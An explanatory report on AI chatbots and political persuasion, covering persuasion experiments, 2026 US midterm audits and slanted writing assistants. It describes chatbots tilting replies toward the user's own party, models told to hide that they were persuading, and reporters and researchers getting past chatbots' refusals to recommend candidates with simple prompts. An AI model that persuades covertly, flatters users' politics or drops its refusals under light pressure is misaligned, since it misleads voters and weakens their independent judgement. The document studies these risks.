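Chen and colleagues repeated this comparison in August 2025 with newer models, and this time the chatbots were more persuasive than the advertisements. On immigration, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20 percentage points, while an advertisement raised it by 13.5. The chatbots also did better on the minimum wage, but a technical fault had shown participants a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers estimated its effect from their earlier study. A second experiment that November had no advertisement. The two experiments had 19,145 participants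 and tested seven models. Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 generally the least.

The researchers attribute the change since their first paper to the models' greater general ability. They may be right, but they also changed the instructions. In the earlier experiments, the chatbots had to listen, show compassion and build rapport, much like the canvassing approach that did poorly in the UK, and they typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. The newer chatbots, told either simply to persuade or to use information, wrote more than 600. Some of the improvement could have come from better instructions and longer replies. The conversations also took longer than a 30-second advertisement, so a campaign with only half a minute of a voter's attention might still do better with the advertisement.

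### What it costs to persuade one voter

In their first paper, Chen and colleagues also considered how a campaign would get people to talk to its chatbot, a problem that most of these experiments leave out. They drew on the political scientist John Zaller, who described persuasion in two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. In an experiment, researchers ensure the first step by paying people to have the conversation, a condition known as forced exposure.

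To include this step, the researchers estimated

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on that person.

In the researchers' experiment, the teacher's video still had an effect of about five percentage points after five weeks. People pay less attention to advertisements in ordinary life, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain there. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Using the lowest, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 who saw the advertisement. They assumed that showing someone an advertisement on YouTube costs five cents, a high price taken from the 2024 campaign, so persuading one person would cost $100.

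Advertisements placed through Meta, Facebook's parent company, invited people to talk to the chatbot, and each conversation cost $3.68. With an effect of five percentage points, persuading one person takes 20 conversations and costs $74. Offering participants a dollar reduced the cost per person persuaded to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, reduced it to $48.

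Chatbots appear to cost between half and three-quarters as much as video advertising, but only because the researchers cut the video's effect to a hundredth and did not reduce the chatbot's at all. The median expert thought that an advertisement would keep 14% of its effect, which would lower the cost of advertising from $100 to about $7. If the chatbot lost half of its effect outside the survey, its cost would double to between $96 and $148. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since the people they paid through Prolific engaged more with it than those who came from Meta. Advertising has had little effect in field experiments, which gives some support to the severe cut, but there is no similar evidence about campaign chatbots, so we cannot tell from this calculation which method is cheaper.

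The phrase "persuaded voter" also overstates the effect. It means someone who supported lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants five weeks later and would not have otherwise. Many of these people would still vote for the same party.

Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement that offered a dollar, only 73, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. The experimental results do not simply carry over to an electorate, mainly because even a large effect on the people who talk to the chatbot becomes small when averaged over everyone invited.

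A company whose chatbot people already use every day would have much less difficulty exposing them to political arguments. Chen and colleagues expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots daily. The experiments cannot show how long such users would stay in a political conversation without being paid.

### How quickly the effects fade

A conversation in September matters to an election in November only if its effect lasts. Four of the studies measured participants' opinions again later.

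| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US presidential candidates | about one month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), UK policies | one month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), US immigration policy | five weeks | roughly 40–57%, depending on the measure |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

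In the last and longest of these follow-ups, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the true figure could be anywhere between 0.4 and 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

Persuasion by chatbot fades, as persuasion by people does. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before polling day, or to repeat them. None of these experiments tested repeated conversations, even though people use chatbots repeatedly. A second conversation might bore the participant, restore the effect of the first, or add to it.

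### From opinions to actions

One of the referees for Lin and colleagues' paper complained that the experiment measured only what people said. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, that measured actions. Chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to another page and enter their name and email address.

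The chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with people who had chatted about a neutral subject. In the first, participants also gave an average of eight pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign. It still raised signing by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for a chatbot that could mix all the strategies.

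Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversations with chatbots change some people's minds and prompt different people to act. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, and produced signatures mostly among those who already did. This resembles the US election experiment, in which the chatbots persuaded opponents and made supporters more willing to vote.

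The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than the signatures. With only eight or 15 conditions to compare, the analysis could easily miss a moderate relationship, especially since every strategy in the second experiment was about equally effective at getting people to sign. The lack of a correlation does not show that people's opinions have no effect on what they do, but it does mean that a chatbot's score for changing opinions is a poor guide to how well it could mobilise people.

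The 2026 study that included debaters also tested real donations. Chatbots and professional canvassers competed to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the chatbots by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

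Signing a petition or giving up a few pence takes little effort and happens straight after the conversation, whereas voting happens later and nobody can check whom a person voted for. These results still matter for noticing a shift in power, because a poll that asks only about attitudes would miss the effect of a chatbot that mobilises people who already agree with it.

### What participants knew

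The experiments also differ in how much the researchers told participants. Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's summary (2025). In the comparison with debaters, participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. In the petition experiments, the researchers instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and explained this to participants afterwards.

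Telling people they are talking to an AI does not seem to make them harder to persuade. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, some chatbots introduced themselves as AI and others as human. The two groups were equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later.

A warning about persuasion has more effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short notice before the conversation, explaining that language models can sound confident, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the notice reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48%. Also telling some participants in the second experiment which way the chatbot would argue gave them no clear extra protection.

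The notice did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general, which suggests that people became more careful about the political conversation without rejecting the technology. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones or merely resisted both. Participants read the notice immediately beforehand, and small print that users have seen many times would probably do less. Even in the experiment, about half of the effect remained.

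Campaigns that admit to using AI may face a different drawback. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK. Each read about a campaign that wanted to talk with them about an issue they cared about, on which they and the campaign disagreed. The descriptions differed on whether a person or a chatbot would talk to them and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

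In both countries, people found the chatbot less acceptable than a human campaigner, by more than half a point on a seven-point scale, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. They also saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to decide for themselves, expected less good to come of it and were keener to avoid future contact, but they were no less willing to take part. People also reacted worse to an open aim to persuade, but combining it with AI did not worsen their reactions by more than the sum of the two effects.

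Nobody in that study talked with a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people would still disapprove after a pleasant conversation with one. If they would, a campaign could persuade voters with a chatbot and still lose some of their goodwill, a loss the persuasion experiments would not measure. The campaign would also have a reason to hide its use of AI, or to present its chatbot as a neutral source of information.

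Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues were in a similar position to people who have been warned, so the same chatbots might have moved unsuspecting voters further. But participants may also, out of politeness, report the change they think the researcher wants, which would make the effect look larger than it was. Politeness is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because some of the change remained a month after the conversation. People who ask an ordinary chatbot about housing have usually had no warning and aren't trying to please a researcher, but no experiment so far has measured how much each of these differences matters.

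## Chatbots in the United States midterm elections of 2026

Americans elected a new Congress and many state governors on 3 November 2026. Most voters who asked a chatbot about the candidates were not paid to do so, unlike the participants in persuasion experiments, and the chatbot usually had no instructions to favour anyone. Researchers estimated how many people used chatbots this way, recorded some of the replies and checked them for slant and errors.

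### How many people asked

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson usually votes Republican, but not for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement. On the Senate race, ChatGPT summarised the Republican's record on immigration. It said the Democrat had published less on the subject, and that it had not assumed she held her party's usual positions. Other voters told NPR they used chatbots to research minor offices that get little news coverage, or to check viral claims.

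Estimates of how many people did something similar vary widely. The lowest is in Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, and 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections. The share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people. Of the people using chatbots this way, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to vote. About 3% of all adults were therefore asking a chatbot for voting suggestions.

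According to the news site Lebanon24, a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC), a civic organisation, and researchers from the Carter Center found that 40% of Americans had used AI for at least one election task, up from 28% in an earlier round.

Differences between the survey questions explain part of the gap. Pew asked whether people were using chatbots to find election information, while NCoC's figure includes anyone who had used AI for any of several tasks. Asking about specific tasks probably reminds people of uses they would not otherwise count. Use also seems to have grown as voting approached. But neither explanation seems sufficient. In the NCoC survey, 25% had used chatbots to learn about candidates for Congress or governor, while about 6% of adults in Pew's survey were using them to find candidates' positions. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds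 of people.

Other polls show how much the question's wording matters. A Rainey Center poll, which the think tank CSIS cites in *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, found that 9% planned to research the midterms with a language model. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* put the share of voters expected to ask chatbots at 15%. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* asked about politics in general, and 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about it. The other 44% did so at least occasionally, which is more than even the NCoC figure.

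For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) surveyed 2,499 adults around Britain's 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots to research political issues. This is higher than Pew's American figure for 2026, even though chatbots had become more popular by then. The most likely reason is that "political issues" covers more than "the 2026 elections". CSIS cites another British survey in which 9% had asked chatbots for political information and 4.5% had used them to help decide how to vote.

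The companies have their own records, but have published little from them. Anthropic examined 250,000 conversations with Claude in October and found that 0.51% concerned elections or voting, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Users mostly asked where candidates stood on issues, not whom to vote for. The percentage is much lower than the survey results, but it is a share of conversations, not people. If users average 40 conversations a month, and one user in five asks about the election in a single conversation, elections account for 0.5% of conversations.

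### Replies that leaned towards the user's own party

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations changed its political replies. Between 31 October and 3 November, the project's researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent the researchers' questions to ChatGPT from the participant's account. Some questions were about candidates' positions or local election news, and others were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living mattered most.

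The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating each setting showed how much replies varied by chance. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the replies from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). The models' input did not indicate which replies had used memory.

With memory on, replies moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on that scale. Replies with memory were at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. Some replies shifted much more. When a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked for voting advice, the reply scored 0 without memory. With memory, it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

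The AI judges found only 2 such recommendations in 576 replies to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Memory also did not change ChatGPT's tone towards the candidates or the political leaning of the websites it cited. The researchers think the slant came from what the replies emphasised. One sign of this, which did not depend on the AI judges, is that replies to Democratic users named the Republican candidate first 48% of the time with memory on, compared with 56% with it off.

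The chatbots' replies moved left for Democrats and right for Republicans, although the Republican shift was too small to be statistically significant on its own. This pattern would divide voters more than it would help either party. The results are preliminary. The researchers wrote the questions, and participants might have asked different ones. The audit also did not test whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

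A tilt in the replies that all users receive would matter more for an election. On a set of news questions that the researchers repeated after the vote, the average rating was about −0.9 (towards the Democratic side) both times, far more than the effect of memory. This does not establish that the replies were unfair, because an accurate account of something that went badly for the Republican administration could receive the same rating.

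Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which houses the project, repeated the audit with 167 users in the same states between 11 and 14 November. The tilt towards the user's own party was slightly smaller and no longer statistically clear, but ChatGPT was more likely to pick a candidate. When asked whom the user should have voted for, given a stated priority, it named a better match in 34 of 616 replies (5.5%), mostly Democrats. Memory made no difference this time, with 17 recommendations in each setting.

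The sources had changed too. OpenAI had arranged for ChatGPT to use information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with election officials. Before the election, 78% of replies to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, and afterwards none did. The share of all replies that cited Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, fell from 38% to 10%. The average reply to a request for advice also shrank from 506 words to 377.

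ChatGPT may have followed a rule that applied only until the vote, or it may have responded to the past tense of the new questions. The researchers could not tell which, or show that the loss of Democracy Works caused the new recommendations. A test run only in mid-November would have misrepresented what ChatGPT told voters during the campaign.

### Recommendations after a longer conversation

In a Yale University study, chatbots recommended candidates far more often. About 2,500 adults in 35 states with Senate races talked with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini during October, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. All of them already used chatbots at least weekly, and could ask about the election in their own words. Most wanted basic information, such as who was running, but 36% asked for help choosing a candidate.

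When users asked chatbots to choose a candidate without describing their views, only Grok recommended one with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. After users shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

ChatGPT's rate in the first Princeton audit was 0.3%. The main reason for the difference is probably the length of the conversation. The Princeton researchers sent one question that mentioned one priority and recorded the first reply. In the Yale study, people could explain their views on several issues and answer the chatbot's questions, which gave it much more information for matching them to a candidate. The percentages also have different bases, because Yale's 79% excludes everyone who did not share their views. The two teams may also have disagreed about whether naming the closest match counts as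 a recommendation.

A smaller test by journalists supports the first explanation. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reporters posed as New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters wrote that they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list that fitted their views, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave one to both the liberal and the conservative voter, but Gemini did not. An audit that stopped after the first refusal would classify all five as neutral.

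Such recommendations may not shift power. A chatbot that matches people to candidates by their own views will often point them to the party they would have chosen anyway, and it may help them in races they know nothing about. But the chatbot also influences which views count because, as the Yale researchers noted, its questions determine what users tell it about themselves and therefore what it recommends. It could recommend a different candidate to the same voter if it asked about healthcare but not crime.

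Chatbots seem to differ in which party's candidates they choose. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test by Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. The studio asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol about nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok named Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%. When the models searched the web first, GPT-6.1 Sol looked more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok looked more often for immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

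OpenAI objected that Convovo had used an API, a direct connection meant for software developers, and had demanded a recommendation. The ordinary ChatGPT app declined when asked the same question. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get past this refusal, and that the app's choices then largely matched the earlier results. The test is most relevant to voters who tell a chatbot nothing about themselves, since the NPR reporters got lists that matched whatever politics they claimed. The difference in search terms could affect many more people, including those who never ask for a recommendation.

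### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot can also keep someone from voting by giving the wrong deadline. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy, tested seven AI products on questions voters ask, and NPR reported the results for October. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error.

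The error rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Roughly a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude told a voter in Michigan that the registration deadlines were later than they really were.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its testing through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The general point is sound, because a model used through an API may lack the consumer chatbot's system prompt and search tools, and the Princeton researchers make the same point. But IFPG answered that it had separately compared Claude's replies through the API with those on the website and found similar results. Anthropic's statement to NPR did not include error rates of its own.

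Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, found at least one factual error in 32.5% of the chatbot replies it evaluated and some problem with citations in 34.7%. But the chatbots rejected conspiracy theories about elections, even when the researchers pressed them. CSIS cites the company Forum AI, which found a material flaw in 90% of replies about the midterms.

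These results are less contradictory than they look. Forum AI counted not only factual errors as flaws, but also partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets. Long replies also contain more claims that can be wrong. If a chatbot makes ten separate claims per reply and 96% of them are true, about a third of its replies will still contain an error, though whether the error matters depends on which claim is wrong.

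In Pew's survey, 8% of adults used chatbots for the election, and 40% of those users wanted information on registration, polling places or postal voting. That is 3.2% of adults. If each asked one question and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, roughly one adult in 500 received a misleading answer. Many of them would have noticed the mistake or seen the correct information elsewhere. The remaining errors would change a result only in a very close race, and only if they affected one party's supporters more than the other's.

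### How far chatbots could have moved opinion

The estimates of use can be combined with the persuasion experiments in a simple formula:

average shift = share exposed × effect × share of the effect that lasts.

For the effect, we can take the 3.9 points on a 100-point scale by which a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters in 2024, a result that Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, highlight. About a third of the effect in that experiment remained a month later. With Pew's 8%, the average shift across the population is 0.08 × 3.9 × ⅓, or about 0.10 points. With the NCoC's 40%, it is about 0.52 points. Changing the assumptions makes a large difference:

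| Assumption | Shift with 8% exposed | Shift with 40% exposed |
|---|---|---|
| All users hear the same side, and a third of the effect lasts | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| All users hear the same side, and none of the effect fades | 0.31 | 1.56 |
| 60% hear one side and 40% the other, and a third of the effect lasts | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The first row almost certainly overstates what ordinary chatbots did in 2026. It assumes that every user met an advocate for the same candidate, but in the audits, chatbots mostly described both candidates and leaned slightly towards the user's own party. It also applies to everyone an effect on the candidate's opponents, whose views had the most room to change.

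Chatbots that inform people without arguing for a side seem to change fewer minds. Macdonald (2026) describes a chatbot that Sevi and colleagues at the University of Toronto built to explain parties' positions. It taught people about politics but had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment on a similar tool for the 2024 election, with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The tool's users expressed a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. Even a neutral chatbot could therefore help one party slightly, if that party's supporters used it more and it actually got them to vote.

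The calculation may underestimate the effect in other ways. It assumes one conversation per person, but Johnson spent hours on his ballot and other voters returned to a chatbot several times. For voters who used a chatbot in the last days of the campaign, the effect had little time to fade, so the second row is closer to the truth. The effect could also be larger in races for minor offices, where people have weaker opinions than they do about Trump.

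The estimates of chatbot use also largely leave out AI summaries in search results, which 65% of Americans encounter at least sometimes, according to figures cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project. CSIS notes that Google says its summaries reach 2.5 billion people a month. Someone who searches for a candidate's name can read an AI summary without choosing to use AI, and might not mention it in a survey.

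The same US experiment also measured the effect on voting, which the shift of 0.52 scale points does not show directly. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people who would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points. If that effect also shrank to a third, and 40% of voters had such a conversation, the candidate would gain 0.28 percentage points. If all of those votes came from the opponent, the gap would change by 0.56 points, just enough to overturn Rivera's half-point lead. If 8% of voters had such a conversation, the gap would change by 0.11 points.

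A popular chatbot that campaigned for one side could therefore decide a very close race. The audits found nothing like that in ordinary use.

### Advertisements and fakes made with AI

AI also reached voters through political advertisements, even if they never consulted a chatbot. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 advertisements made with AI tools. Of these, 80% came from Republicans or Republican-leaning groups, and 69% did not disclose the use of AI. Scripps News' *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* reports a poll in which more than four in ten registered voters said they had seen something in a political advertisement that they took to be real and later found was AI-generated.

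The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, nevertheless concluded that AI disinformation had not disrupted the election, just as it had not in 2024. Its reasons are similar to those Simon and Altay gave about earlier elections. But Cato judged this soon after the vote and cited no measurement of how the fakes affected voters' opinions.

In a survey of Connecticut, New York and New Jersey, described in WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026), more than half of voters believed they had seen political content made partly with AI, including over two-thirds of those aged 18 to 34. Such polls do not establish how many voters saw fakes, because some of the content may have been genuine and some of the remaining voters may have seen fakes without realising it. They also do not show whether fakes changed votes, since a person can be fooled by a fake scene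 and still vote as they intended.

### AI as an election issue, and as a source of jobs

The clearest political effect of AI in 2026 came from voters' views of the technology. Companies were building large data centres to run AI systems, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called these centres a major factor in their vote. Large majorities, both nationally and in every closely contested Senate state, opposed having one in their own community. Several winning Democrats, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, had made the issue central to their campaigns.

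CBS says opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, because most voters who opposed the centres voted Democratic. But those voters may have supported Democrats anyway, in which case the issue won the party no votes. Most Republicans also opposed a new data centre nearby, and they still voted predominantly Republican. Cato points out that fewer than 1% of voters in an October poll by The New York Times and Siena named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. People may call something a major factor when a pollster asks about it, even if they would not have raised it themselves.

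Still, AI had clearly become a political issue. Candidates gave speeches about it, pollsters asked about it, and voters in a number of places passed measures to restrict data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. People know whether they object to a data centre, but they are much less likely to know that a chatbot described one candidate's strengths first because of something they had told it months earlier.

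AI may also have changed votes through the labour market, which would be harder for voters to see. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) studied the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. They used millions of job advertisements to measure how much employers' demand for AI workers had grown in each county, relative to the number of unemployed people. To separate the effect of AI from other local changes, they used a shift-share design, which combined each county's mix of occupations with the surge in AI adoption after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This design assumes that the surge affected counties differently because of their existing jobs, not because their politics were already changing.

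Where demand for AI workers rose by one standard deviation, an increase of only about 0.1% in the share of AI vacancies, the Democratic vote share rose by 3.4 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to moderate voters rewarding the president's party, then the Democrats, for a stronger local economy, and to new jobs attracting highly educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic.

An effect of 3.4 points is large for such a small change in vacancies. The researchers accounted for trade, robots and the pandemic, among other things, but places adopting AI may have differed in ways they did not measure. The estimate also compares counties, so it does not mean that AI raised the Democratic vote nationally by 3.4 points. For example, when a Democrat moves to another county for a job, the new county becomes more Democratic and the old one less so, even though no one has changed their mind.

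The result is also hard to apply to 2026, because the president was a Republican by then. If AI was still creating jobs, moderates might have rewarded the Republicans, while educated workers continued to help Democrats in the places they moved to. Antoniades and colleagues limit their argument to presidential elections. But if their estimate is even partly right, AI was already affecting votes in 2024 in a way that an audit of chatbot replies could not detect.

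### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured whether a chatbot changed how anyone voted. Pew counted users, the Princeton team rated replies, and IFPG checked facts. The Yale study came closest because it recorded real voters asking for advice, but it did not establish whether they followed the recommendations. This stage of the research also did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or politically biased.

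Bode and Groome (2026) wrote after the vote, in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, that fundamental questions remained about AI's reliability and effectiveness. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a team including the MIT political scientist Adam Berinsky was still developing ways to analyse chatbot replies from the campaign and considered it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

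To measure the effect on votes, researchers would have needed to vary what voters encountered. They could have encouraged a random half of a large group to research their ballots with a chatbot, then compared the two halves' reported votes and their turnout in public records. A similar comparison for AI search summaries would have been harder, because a voter can see one just by looking up a candidate's name.

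## Everyday use of chatbots that are not trying to persuade

Elections make up only a small part of people's political conversations with chatbots. Someone who asks for a summary of a court ruling, or for help with a letter to the council, isn't asking for advice on how to vote, and nobody has told the chatbot to give any. But people make such requests all year round, so even a slight slant in the replies could influence them repeatedly.

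### What people ask

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify what users wrote in 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. Politics, defined broadly as anything to do with public power, from wars to benefit forms, came up in 3.9% of them. Users asked for information or an explanation in 64.7% of about 249,000 political messages, for help with writing in 13.0%, and for work on a document, such as a translation, in 11.8%. They expressed an opinion or argued a point in only 9.4%.

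In the largest of the three datasets, 4.8% of political conversations were about elections and voting, compared with 18.7% each for legislation and government services. About one in 630 conversations overall was about elections. Anthropic's figure for Claude in October 2026 was three times as high, which is unsurprising in the month before a vote.

Zu then examined how the result of the 2024 US presidential election changed these conversations. The Associated Press, a news agency whose calls many Americans treat as final, declared Donald Trump the winner on 6 November. People had known the election date in advance, but not the result. Zu fitted one trend to conversations just before the call and another to those just after it, then measured the gap between the trends at the moment of the call. If nothing else changed abruptly at that moment, the gap is the effect of the result. Users outside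 the United States served as a comparison.

The share of conversations that touched on politics rose by 3.9 percentage points in the United States and by 1.0 point elsewhere. In Americans' political conversations, the share in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4. Neither share changed clearly abroad. Americans also took more positions on political subjects other than the election, so the increase did not come only from more people discussing the result. The timing is less exact than the method implies, because Zu also found increases with a cutoff six hours earlier, when many people could already see who was winning.

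This is an effect of an election on conversations with chatbots, and it does not show whether the conversations affect elections. Zu classified users' messages but not the chatbots' replies, and had no later record of the users' opinions.

The datasets also limit what the percentages mean:

- WildChat comes from a free public service that ran on OpenAI's models, whose users agreed that their conversations could be published. Politics came up in 3.3% of them.
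- LMSYS-Chat comes from a website where people try out and compare models. The figure there was 3.9%.
- ShareChat consists of conversations that users had made public through a link. The figure was 18.7%, presumably because people share what they think others will want to read.

None of these is a random sample of chatbot users, and people who know that strangers may read their messages may ask different questions. Only WildChat records both time and place, so the finding about the election call depends on it. The classification agreed with human coders on 85% of 3,000 test messages, and most of the errors were nonpolitical messages counted as political.

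Still, people in all three datasets mostly wanted something explained or written, so any influence chatbots have on them probably comes from which facts the chatbots include and how they phrase them.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) introduced the term latent persuasion in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is either good or bad for society.

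Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue for the side it favoured. In a survey afterwards, the two assistants had also shifted opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in answers. Of those whose assistant had favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided.

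Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the assistant influenced even those who spent four to six minutes on the task. Only 10% of participants who probably agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed.

The researchers hid the assistant's slant from participants, but the slant was deliberate and strong. In early trials, GPT-3 abandoned its assigned opinion when a writer argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers had to repeat the hidden instruction throughout the text. An ordinary assistant might therefore echo its users more often than it changes their minds. The experiment is better evidence of what a company could do with a slanted assistant than of what ordinary assistants already do. It also covered only one topic, on which many people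 have no firm view, and measured opinions within minutes.

A follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026 addressed some of these limits. In two experiments on 2,582 people, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports, and many Americans feel strongly about both. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text.

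Warnings about bias made no meaningful difference in these experiments, but the short notice that Orchinik and Rand tested halved the effect of a chatbot that argued openly. This may be because a suggested phrase becomes part of the writer's own sentence, which makes it harder to resist than someone else's argument.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation. Writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant chose which ideas they saw. Most people can think of points on both sides of a question such as the death penalty. If an assistant keeps suggesting points against it, a writer can agree with each one and end up with a more one-sided text than they would have written alone. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and its assistant was also deliberately slanted.

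Ordinary models have slants too. *IssueBench* (2025) tested several of them with about 2.5 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues and found that their slants were very similar on most issues. Someone who switched to a rival product would often get the same slant. Slants can also spread through what users write, since hundreds of millions of people now draft or edit text with AI, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026).

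### Accurate summaries that move opinion

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested a model without a hidden political instruction. Their 1,912 participants read about two events in American history: a general strike in Seattle in 1919, and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers told GPT-4o either to write only as a historian and teacher or to take a liberal or conservative view. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

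Afterwards, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
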